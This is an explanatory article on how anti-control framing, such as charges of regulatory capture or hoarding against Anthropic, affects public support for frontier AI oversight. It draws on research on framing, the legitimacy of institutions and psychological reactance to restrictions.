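# How anti-control framing shapes public support for AI oversight

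## What anti-control framing is

Anti-control framing is a way of arguing against a safety restriction by presenting it as an illegitimate use of power over people. Opponents of a smoking ban, a vaccine mandate or a limit on an AI model use it when they question what right the people behind the measure have to impose it, what those people stand to gain, and what everyone else loses. Opponents can also argue about effects, saying that the measure will not work, that it costs too much, or that the danger is imaginary, but those arguments are not anti-control framing. Calling an argument anti-control framing does not imply that it is wrong, and some of these accusations are true.

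The restrictions discussed here apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI oversight means the rules and checks that governments, independent evaluators or the developers themselves apply to these models.

### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations count for more than others. Many researchers still use the definition that the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). He defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. He wrote that frames define a problem, name its cause, judge it morally and propose a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war, which treated certain civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic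 aggression as the moral offence and US support for the other side as the remedy.

A single sentence can supply most of an anti-control frame. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported the post, which was part of a longer quarrel over state AI laws.

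Sacks defines the problem as regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or one firm in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. This shifts the reader's concern from dangerous models to the rules. He presents the cause as a single company acting on purpose. "Strategy" implies a plan, and "sophisticated" leaves little room for the kinder reading that Anthropic believes its own warnings and happens to benefit from them. "Fear-mongering" expresses the moral judgment, since a monger is a seller and the word presents the warnings as something Anthropic sells.

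Sacks's sentence offers no remedy, but Entman allowed that a frame need not perform all four functions. Sacks came closer to a remedy in his next sentence, where he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he has also argued that separate state rules risk creating a "patchwork" that would stifle innovation. The remedy that fits this diagnosis is preemption, a national law that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.

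Entman thought that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Sacks's sentence omits what the state rules require. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before releasing the model. A reader who starts from that requirement would instead consider whether publishing such a report is too much to ask of an AI company. A frame can change which question readers consider without stating anything false.

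### The four charges

Anti-control frames make four distinct charges, and most real examples rest on at least one of them:

- The rule takes away freedom. William Crissy, an American marketing professor, warned that the price of restricting cigarette advertising would be "the erosion of consumer freedom and the free market economy", a remark that *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* quotes.
- The rule serves those who ask for it. Sacks's sentence about Anthropic is an example.
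- Those who restrict the thing are hoarding it. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026 and cited security, some critics suspected an excuse for protecting its market position.
- The controller is unfit or unaccountable. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California, as Nolan reported.

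The charges need different answers. A smoker who objects to losing a free choice will object whoever enforces the rule, while a person who distrusts the controller might welcome the same rule if someone else enforced it. The capture charge is weaker if the rule burdens its sponsor as much as the sponsor's rivals. Unlike the other charges, the hoarding charge doesn't require a law, because a company can attract it by restricting its own product. Someone who believes that Anthropic is keeping a powerful model for its friends may want the model released to everybody, but may equally want more control, with the government deciding who gets it.

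Critics often stop short of the full hoarding charge, in which safety is merely the excuse. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in an AI newsletter, objected that Anthropic was promoting fears about its model while "withholding access from all but a small number of selected parties". It compared this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early text generator that the company held back in 2019, citing disinformation and spam. The article expressed suspicion of a publicity tactic, but granted that Anthropic's caution might be justified.

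Much of the opposition to AI rules doesn't use anti-control framing. Krishnan, for example, also warned that overregulation could hand China the lead in AI. That is an argument about consequences, and a person could accept it while believing that regulators are honest and entitled to regulate.

### Frames, factual claims and lies

Evidence can show that a factual claim is true or false. A lie is a claim the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. A frame is a selection and arrangement of considerations, and it may contain true claims, false claims, lies, or no checkable claims.

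The tobacco industry's campaign against the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization treaty, shows how a frame differs from a factual claim or a lie. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, a study of company documents, identified eight core frames that tobacco firms used around the negotiations. One presented the treaty as an economic threat. That frame included the factual claim that tobacco control damages national economies, a fear that a 1999 World Bank report had already found largely unfounded. The finding undermines the claim, but it does not settle whether a government should judge a health treaty by its economic effects, which is the part the frame contributes. It also does not prove that the companies lied, because that would require evidence of what their executives believed.

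Sacks's sentence likewise implies three separate claims: that Anthropic works to get AI rules passed, that those rules would favour Anthropic, and that the company exaggerates dangers to get them. The first is a matter of record, as Nolan describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab to have backed SB 53. The second depends on whom the rules cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments by the think tank CSIS, found that American bills often apply only above high thresholds of computing power, cost or revenue. That makes direct harm to small startups less likely, but leaves open how the rules affect Anthropic's large competitors. The claim about exaggeration is the most serious moral charge and the hardest to check, because it concerns motive.

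An anti-control charge needs only a restriction, a party behind it, and an interest that the party is hiding. A speaker can name all three whether or not the interest exists, so a true charge and a false one can be worded identically. Companies do sometimes bend regulation to their advantage, and governments do sometimes use safety as a pretext.

In tobacco policy, the phrase "nanny state" can express a sincere principle or serve a commercial interest. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking* traces the phrase to economic liberals who cite John Stuart Mill's principle that government may interfere with a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. The same article notes that some scholars suspect the tobacco industry of staging criticism of state intervention to protect its market. These accounts could both be correct, since different speakers may have different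 motives. A speaker's motive doesn't affect the strength of Mill's principle.

The speakers' financial interests are a good reason to check what they say, but they don't show whether Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators. Gizmodo answered Sacks by pointing out that he had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Reid Hoffman, who publicly defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

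### The kinds of oversight at stake

Testing before release means evaluators probe a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. This was still voluntary at the US federal level in mid-2026. CSIS lists agreements between the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Illinois goes further by requiring third-party evaluation, which legislators in California and New York considered requiring but then dropped.

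Incident reporting laws require developers to tell an authority when something goes badly wrong. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's deadline is fifteen days, or twenty-four hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, and New York's is seventy-two hours. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that companies may underreport because the duty's scope is uncertain.

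Limits on access restrict who may use a model without eliminating the model. Developers can set these limits, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and so can governments. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive blocked access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who are not US citizens. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators want to give the government a broader power to block unsafe models, and their draft would also override state AI laws.

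The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also lists the limits on this power. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The Secretary has to justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing, and the developer can go to court. These limits look like an answer to the charge that the controller is unaccountable, since none of them makes a model safer.

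Limits on open-weight release are the most contentious of the four. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a user with enough computing power can then do anything with the model, including carry out cyberattacks. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it loses control once it publishes the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control. A limit on release therefore has to come before anyone has misused the model.

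Unlike a duty to report incidents, such a limit also takes something away from ordinary users, so the charge of restricting freedom fits it much better. In the United States, the charge can also be made on constitutional grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should still include free-speech protections. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that as of October 2026 Washington had not banned even Chinese open-weight models. But the idea was under discussion, and a month later Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

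### Supporting a rule and accepting the overseer

Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that an authority has the right to make and enforce a rule, even among people who dislike the rule. Philosophers also use the word for authority that deserves obedience, but here it refers only to what people believe.

Political scientists developed the distinction largely by studying courts, which have neither money nor an army to enforce their rulings. *Legitimacy Is for Losers* (Gibson, 2015) separates "specific support", which is satisfaction with what an institution is currently doing, from "diffuse support", which is a commitment to the institution that survives disappointment. People who get the ruling they wanted don't need to see the court as legitimate to accept it, so the test of legitimacy is whether the people who lost accept it too.

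Researchers can measure whether people see an institution as legitimate separately from whether they like its decisions. Tyler and Rasinski (1991), in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy*, reanalysed a 1987 American survey about the Supreme Court. To measure legitimacy, the survey asked, for example, whether it might be better to do away with the Court if it kept making decisions that the people disagreed with. Another question asked whether the Court's decisions were too liberal, too conservative or about right. Satisfaction with the decisions correlated only weakly with legitimacy, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Belief that the Court decided cases fairly correlated with legitimacy at 0.42. However, the question about decisions was a crude measure of satisfaction, and Tyler and Rasinski called its interpretation ambiguous.

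The two kinds of support are not completely separate either. Gibson reports an average correlation of 0.33 between them across high courts in several countries. He also describes an experiment by the political scientists Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston, in which people who learned that the Court had ruled against their view on internet monitoring expressed less support for the Court itself. Gibson disputes how much a single decision can reduce that support. He expects loyalty to wear away through repeated disappointments.

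A person may want strict testing of frontier AI models but refuse to accept the Commerce Department, or Anthropic, as the tester. Another may think a limit on access is foolish but comply because a lawful authority imposed it. Pollsters who ask only whether AI models should undergo safety testing will miss this difference. Anti-control frames mainly concern the overseer's legitimacy. Sacks did not write that AI models should go untested, and a reader could agree with his whole post and still want someone else to test them.

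Courts can also draw on what the political scientist David Easton called a "reservoir of goodwill", which the US Supreme Court has had more than two centuries to build. The FRONTIER Act would give much of its oversight to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office that does not yet exist and so has had no time to build such goodwill.

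## How a frame changes an opinion

Someone can become less willing to let the government test AI models after reading Sacks's post about Anthropic, even if they learn nothing new about what the models can do. Political psychologists often explain this kind of change with the expectancy-value model, which treats an attitude as a weighted sum of the considerations a person brings to an issue.

### Values and weights

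The model is one line of algebra:

A = Σ vᵢwᵢ

A is the person's attitude to a policy. Each consideration i has a value vᵢ, which is how good or bad the policy looks on that point alone, and a weight wᵢ, which is how much the point counts. The weights add up to 1, so one consideration can gain weight only if another loses some.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is thinking about a rule that would make developers test AI models before release. She rates the safety benefit at +6 and the loss of freedom at −4. Safety matters more to her, so it has a weight of 0.7 and freedom has 0.3:

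(6 × 0.7) + (−4 × 0.3) = 4.2 − 1.2 = 3.0

She then hears several people describe the rule as an attempt to control what the public may use. Freedom now seems to her to be the main issue, and the weights shift to 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for freedom:

(6 × 0.4) + (−4 × 0.6) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0

She has gone from supporting the rule to being indifferent to it, although she hasn't changed her mind about how much safety it would bring or how much freedom it would take away.

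Ordinary persuasion changes the values instead. If her weights had stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, an opponent of the rule could have brought her to 0 only by convincing her that the safety benefit was about +1.7 or that the loss of freedom was −14. That would take evidence, or at least a checkable factual claim, which a shift in weights doesn't require.

This distinction can be tested, because new information should mainly move people who didn't already have it, whereas changing how much weight a consideration gets works only on people who already hold it. Political psychologists compared more and less sophisticated audiences in an experiment, and the results supported their view that framing is more than persuasion as traditionally understood.

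The freedom charge fits this account well because nearly everyone already believes that rules restrict people. The capture and hoarding charges fit it less well. Before hearing Sacks, the woman in the example may never have considered that a company might want the rule for its own gain. If she now rates that consideration at −5 and gives it a weight of 0.3, and the two older considerations share the remaining 0.7 in their original proportions, her attitude falls from 3.0 to 0.6. Part of that fall comes from a new and possibly false belief about Anthropic. An anti-control frame can therefore change values and weights at once.

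Researchers don't suppose that people actually do these sums, and they can't observe a weight directly. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, the psychologists who developed the model, used the second term to mean how likely a person thought it was that the object had the attribute. Framing researchers reinterpreted it as the attribute's importance. Evidence can contradict a belief about likelihood, but evidence alone can't settle how much freedom ought to count against safety.

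### How a consideration comes to count

In *Framing Theory* (2007), political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out three conditions for a consideration to affect an opinion. It must be available, meaning the person has it in memory and understands it. It must be accessible, meaning it comes to mind when the person thinks about the issue. The person may also ask whether it is applicable, meaning relevant and strong enough to bear on the decision.

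Someone who has never heard of regulatory capture can't be moved by the phrase alone, because the consideration isn't available to them. Someone who knows the idea from banking may not think of it when the subject is AI, but a post like Sacks's makes it accessible. That reader may still decide that it isn't applicable, for instance after learning that the rule would burden Anthropic too. Chong and Druckman argue that people judge whether a consideration is applicable only when they have some motivation to think or when they hear competing arguments. Otherwise, they tend to rely on whatever comes to mind.

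Researchers once thought that frames changed opinions mainly by making some considerations come to mind more easily, an effect called accessibility. *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) tested that idea in one of the best-known experiments on framing. Participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which treated the rally either as a matter of free speech or as a disruption of public order. Those who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan.

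The researchers also found that the frames did not affect how readily ideas about free speech and public order came to participants' minds, but did change how important participants thought public order was. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same results. This favours the expectancy-value model's explanation, that frames change the weight people give to a consideration, over the explanation that frames make some ideas come to mind more easily.

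Only the importance people gave to public order changed. If the same thing happens with AI, a speaker who talks about freedom may persuade people mainly by making safety seem less important, without making them care more about freedom. However, people who have just formed an opinion may report whatever priorities would justify it, in which case the change in importance would be a result of the new opinion and not its cause.

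### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

An equivalence frame describes the same facts in different words. In the standard example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

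"200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both possible outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) traced part of the framing effect to this mismatch. Some of the effect remained when both options were fully described, but that finding came from only 97 people. DeKay repeated the experiment in 2026 with a sample of 1,697 that closely matched the US population, and 477 of them chose between fully described options. The effect persisted, so the mismatch explains only part of it.

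Equivalence frames also affect how people see public problems. The political scientist Amy Lerman reports experiments on diverse issues in which people consistently evaluated a problem differently depending on whether logically equivalent statistics were worded negatively or positively. People would probably be more concerned if a regulator reported that 5 of 100 AI models failed a safety test than if it reported that 95 passed.

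Anti-control frames are nearly always emphasis frames, which direct attention to different considerations. An experiment that compares "this rule protects the public" with "this rule protects Anthropic" changes the topic and the information along with the emphasis, so its results may show ordinary persuasion. Michael Cacciatore, Dietram Scheufele and Shanto Iyengar made this objection in *The End of Framing as We Know It* (2016) and proposed keeping the word "framing" for equivalence frames, which present the same fact in different words. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus tried to separate the effects of information and emphasis in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, and concluded that information changed opinions more.

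This is a serious problem for the worked example above, in which opinion changes only because the weights change. It matters less to the question of whether anti-control messages work, since Sacks's readers received the emphasis and the accusation together. But it affects how best to reply. A correction might win back people who turned against a rule because they came to believe something false about its sponsor, but it won't win back people who have only come to care more about freedom.

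### When people hear both sides

Early framing experiments usually gave each participant one side of the argument, and the effects could be very large. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported one example in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). The share of respondents who would allow a hate group to hold a rally was 85 per cent when the survey question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, and 45 per cent when it began by mentioning the risk of violence.

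When Sniderman and Theriault gave respondents arguments from both sides, people tended to take the position that matched their existing principles. Sniderman and Theriault thought it was wrong to infer from a 40-point gap that most people have no real opinion, because people in a political argument normally hear both sides. On this view, a one-sided frame can pull people away from their own values, and a competing frame helps them return to them.

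In the simplest case of competition under the expectancy-value model, the two frames shift the weights in opposite directions. If a counter-frame about dangerous models moved the woman in the example halfway back, to weights of 0.55 and 0.45, her attitude would be 1.5. Chong and Druckman found that real competition is less even. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they tested frames about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to rally, on students and other adults. They first had other people rate the arguments so they could compare strong frames with weak ones.

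Chong and Druckman measured a frame's strength by how convincing people found it. On urban growth, preserving open space was a strong argument for limits, and economic cost was a strong argument against them. The claim that voters lacked the knowledge to decide the question was weak. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out. A strong frame beat a weak one, and people sometimes reacted against a weak frame by moving the other way. A frame's strength mattered more than how often participants saw it. Competition between frames changed their effects but did not remove them. This is less comforting than Sniderman and Theriault's result, because a frame can be strong without being true or relevant.

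The order in which people hear frames may also matter. Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, described political candidates to participants both negatively and positively, varying which description came first. Switching from a negative to a positive description tended to change people's preferences less than switching from positive to negative. The pattern held even when participants knew the candidates' parties.

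If the result for candidates also holds for policies, the alarming description people hear first would have an advantage, whichever side it comes from. Opponents of AI oversight can call it a power grab, but supporters can warn that an AI model could help someone build a weapon. The result would mainly hurt those who have to answer an accusation with reassurance.

### Who is speaking

*On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) tested whether a frame's effect on opinion depends on its source. Druckman gave participants arguments about government aid to the poor that stressed either the humanitarian need or the public expense. He attributed the arguments to either Colin Powell, the widely respected former general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. In a companion experiment, he attributed an article about a Klan rally to either the *New York Times* or the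 *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The frames changed opinions only when they came from Powell or the *Times*.

Druckman took this as evidence that people use frames as guidance and choose whose guidance to follow. It also suggests why the capture charge is so useful to opponents of a rule. A listener who accepts that Anthropic is selling fear has a reason to discount the company's later warnings about dangerous models. The charge may therefore weaken those warnings more than it changes opinions about the rule being debated.

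A source's credibility depends on the audience. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) concluded that a shared political identity between source and listener is an important factor in how well a frame works, though their results were mixed when participants heard competing frames.

A trusted source can even reduce the weight people give to freedom. The psychology news site PsyPost describes an online experiment with 1,305 American adults, half of whom had voted for Donald Trump in 2024. One group read statements against free speech, adapted from real remarks by Trump and by officials such as Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Reading them increased support for censorship among Trump's voters. American conservatives often invoke free speech, so this is some evidence that people's attachment to freedom varies with who asks them to give it up.

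Party leaders don't always sway opinion. In another American experiment, respondents read hypothetical tweets by prominent politicians from their own party or the other one about online disinformation, and the tweets did not consistently shift their views on regulating it.

### How large the effects are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), the broadest summary of this research, is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 138 experiments on political framing. Overall, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in more realistic experiments, where frames competed. Effects on behaviour were negligible.

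By convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. If a frame against a policy had a medium effect, the average person who heard it would be more opposed to the policy than roughly 69 per cent of those who hadn't. With a small effect the figure would be 58 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50. Small shifts can still decide a close referendum, but they are much smaller than the 40-point gap in the rally survey, which came from one-sided questions that people answered on the spot.

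Recent replications found still smaller effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated experiments on three highly cited messaging strategies, in five studies with 3,216 people. They found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

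This megastudy is better evidence than many of the older experiments because a journal accepted its plan before the researchers collected the data, so they could not quietly drop disappointing results. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally, contrary to the popular advice that each audience needs a message fitted to its own values. The researchers had trouble working out why the successful messages worked, because the most effective ones changed several intermediate beliefs and feelings at once. Even with very large samples, it is hard to separate changes in weights from changes in values.

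One well-known source of that advice was a 2016 experiment in which Christopher Wolsko and colleagues presented environmental protection to conservatives as a patriotic duty. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer repeated it with a preregistered design in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (2026) and, as the title suggests, were cautious about the method.

Most Americans have already heard many messages about climate change, and frames may have more effect on a newer subject. Even so, evidence from real campaigns also suggests that messages have limited effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of canvassing, calls and advertising on which candidate people chose was zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot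 measure votes, where party labels help voters less. Daniel Hopkins (2018) studied the American health care debate of 2009 and 2010, in which opponents falsely claimed that the reform would create "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. He called the influence of such rhetoric "limited but real".

### How long they last

Most framing experiments measure opinions within minutes of showing people the frame. Those that survey the same people again later usually find that part of the effect has gone. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that about half of the initial effect of reading an op-ed had disappeared after ten days, but the rest was still there after a month. An op-ed contains facts and arguments as well as a frame, so the lasting half may be due more to that information than to the frame. Experiments on campaign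 advertising have found that effects fade much faster.

More recent evidence comes from American experiments on partisan news. In November 2017, political scientists gave some respondents a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, others an MSNBC article in favour, and the rest an article about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinions in a conservative direction by about 0.13 standard deviations, and the estimate was almost unchanged a week later. The margin of error just included zero. The MSNBC article had a smaller effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero and which had disappeared by the second week.

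In July 2021, the same team showed people articles and video clips for and against breaking up large technology companies, a subject closer to AI regulation. Again, some effects lasted more than a week. Only 1,487 of the 3,816 people who took the first survey about the articles completed the second, but the researchers found no sign that the dropouts had distorted the comparison.

The effect of competing arguments depends partly on when people hear them. Chong and Druckman followed people over time in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), partly with arguments about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law that critics attacked as a threat to civil liberties. When days or weeks separated the two sides' arguments, most people gave more weight to whatever they had heard last, because the earlier message had faded. But among people who had thought carefully about the first message, opinions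 stayed stable and the first argument kept its advantage. A campaign against a rule might therefore gain as much from making its case just before a vote as from having the better argument, at least among voters who aren't paying close attention.

### What people already think

A frame is less likely to change whether a person supports a rule when their considerations mostly point the same way. Suppose another hypothetical voter rates the safety benefit of the testing rule at +9 and the loss of freedom at only −1. The anti-control frame shifts his weights as it did the first voter's, from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. His attitude falls by the same amount, from 6.0 to 3.0, but he still supports the rule, so a yes-or-no poll would register no change. Answers change mainly among people who see both a serious benefit and a serious cost.

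Frames also have less effect on people who care about the issue. In *Issue Importance as a Moderator of Framing Effects* (2009), Sophie Lecheler, Claes de Vreese and Slothuus compared an issue that participants considered important with one they did not. The frames had a considerable effect on opinions about the unimportant issue and none on opinions about the important one. People who have given AI testing little thought should therefore be easier to persuade than committed supporters or opponents, and their new opinions should be easier to reverse.

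Experiments can also miss a frame's effect because participants have encountered it before, a problem Druckman and Leeper called pretreatment in a 2012 paper. If participants have already heard that AI rules are a corporate power grab, repeating the claim may not change their opinions. The experiment would then find no effect even if the frame had persuaded a large part of the country the month before, so a null result doesn't necessarily mean that the frame is weak.

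To tell these apart, researchers have to know what people heard before the experiment. In *Issue Framing Effects Across Information Environments*, Gramacho, Vidigal and Stabile (2025) followed a single issue frame for 40 months, before and after a reform of Brazil's social security system became major news. To measure how prominent it was in the media, they analysed 2,862 articles from the country's three major newspapers and 47 hours of its most watched television news programme, which is more than most framing studies do.

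### Repetition and strength

Evidence on whether repeating a frame increases its effect is mixed. Some experiments have found that several negative news stories about a group reduce tolerance for it more than one story does, and that a second exposure to partisan news has a further but smaller effect. Others have found that repetition adds nothing. Chong and Druckman's finding that a frame's strength matters more than its frequency would suggest that opponents of AI rules should look for a better argument before they buy more advertising.

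Outside the laboratory, stronger frames also tend to be heard more often. Politicians and companies try out many phrases and keep using those that get a response, so the frames people hear most are often the ones that were already most effective. Familiarity may also make an argument seem stronger. Chong and Druckman's method of asking people to rate the arguments beforehand doesn't fully separate strength from frequency, because the raters had heard the same politics as everyone else in the country. They may have rated economic cost as a strong argument against limits on growth partly because they had heard it used against so many other policies.

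An experiment could in principle separate the two by assigning people at random to hear a frame once, twice or not at all. The political scientists who ran the marijuana experiment wanted to know whether the effects of partisan news accumulate in this way, but decided that a large enough test was virtually infeasible. A rough calculation shows why. If one article moves opinion by 0.13 standard deviations, as the Fox News article did, researchers need about 1,900 people, in two equal groups, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If reading one article changes the effect of a later one by half that amount, detecting the change takes four groups and about 30,000 people, roughly four times the 7,385 who took the first survey in 2017.

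## When people resist a restriction and when they come to accept it

Telling people that a rule takes away their freedom can make them angry and make them want the forbidden thing more. Psychologists explain this by reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is being threatened or taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966.

### How reactance works

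*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on reactance theory, describes four steps. First, people believe they have a freedom. They must know about it and feel able to use it, so someone who has never heard of open-weight models won't feel they have lost one. Second, something eliminates the freedom, as a ban does, or threatens it, as an advertisement telling people to drink less does. Third, the threat arouses reactance, and more severe threats arouse more of it. Fourth, people try to get the freedom back.

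The most direct way to regain a restricted freedom is to disobey. When the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students who were now too young drank more. People who can't disobey may encourage others to, or become hostile to whoever imposed the restriction. They may also come to value the forbidden thing more. In an early experiment by Brehm and colleagues, participants rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. An ordinary person can do little to regain access to an AI model that a company or government has withheld, so hostility to the company or government may be the easiest response left, and anti-control frames give people language for expressing it.

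Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, and early researchers inferred it from what people did next. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed measuring it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a typical version of their questionnaire. People rated how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry a message made them, and whether their thoughts about it were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. Their reactance score was the average of these ratings. A meta-analysis of 20 studies, cited in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, supported the combined measure.

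The same questionnaire measures perceived threat separately, with items such as "The message tried to manipulate me." A reader who believes Sacks's charge of fear-mongering would probably agree with that item after reading a safety warning from Anthropic, even if the warning forbade nothing. The capture charge might therefore itself provoke some reactance.

Messages that use "must", "ought" or "should" tend to provoke more reactance than messages that use "perhaps" or "maybe". In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment with about 500 people on changes to smart thermostat settings, wording accounted for roughly 13 per cent of the variation in how threatened people felt. Leaving out the reason for the change also raised anger by about 0.3 standard deviations and negative thoughts by about 0.4. Regulators can't write "perhaps" into a law, so they have more to gain from explaining a rule than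 from softening it. *Vaccination policy reactance* cites earlier evidence that a mandate provoked less reactance when people learned how high vaccination rates protect those who can't have the vaccine.

### Rules that might still be stopped

People sometimes come to accept a restriction by persuading themselves that it is good, or that what it forbids never mattered much. Psychologists call this rationalisation. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction that is certain to take effect and resist one that might not.

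Seventy-six students first read that experts believed lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. The students then rated how much they would support lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

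Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (a standardised effect of 0.26), and those who thought it might fail viewed them less favourably (−0.18, just short of conventional statistical significance). Frequent drivers accounted for both results, with effects of 0.41 and −0.40, while students who seldom drove showed neither reactance nor rationalisation.

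The second study asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. Some read that the ban was certain, and others that officials might vote it down. People facing a certain ban said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, and people facing an uncertain one said it mattered more. The effect was the same whether the chance of defeat was "quite small" or "reasonable". Half the participants read about a ban in India instead, and their attitudes didn't change. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people took possible opposition to a law as a sign that it was bad, because they could have drawn the same conclusion about the law in India.

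The evidence for this result is thin. The groups averaged about 25 people in the first study and 32 in the second, and there seems to be no direct replication. *Turning Restriction Into Change*, a related experiment with about 110 people, compared voluntary and mandatory versions of an environmental initiative. It found no significant rise in reactance under either mandatory version, but it was too small to rule one out. Laurin and colleagues also relied on older research into cognitive dissonance. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, 39 laboratories tested 4,898 people and failed to confirm one of that field's classic effects. Participants in the replication wrote essays, some against their own views, so the failure weakens the research behind the 2012 studies more than the studies themselves.

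Field evidence is more encouraging. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin surveyed people just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days after it began than in the days before. Ontarians did the same with a smoking ban, and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. Laurin preregistered one of the three studies. People already expected all three changes, so the results support the theory's claim about acceptance but don't test its claim that uncertainty provokes resistance. Support for smoking bans has also tended to grow after governments adopt them.

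If the theory is right, resistance to a rule should peak while legislators are debating it and fall once it is settled. Polls taken during the debate would then understate the support the rule would have as law, at least among people it affects.

However, few AI rules are settled by the standard of Laurin and colleagues, who counted a restriction as uncertain if it was temporary, hard to enforce, awaiting approval or at risk of repeal. Congress could still override California's SB 53. People who dislike an order suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act would also have a reason to keep fighting it, because the Act provides for expiry dates and court challenges.

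Opponents can also keep people's attention on a restriction by using an anti-control frame for years after the law passes. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare for it.

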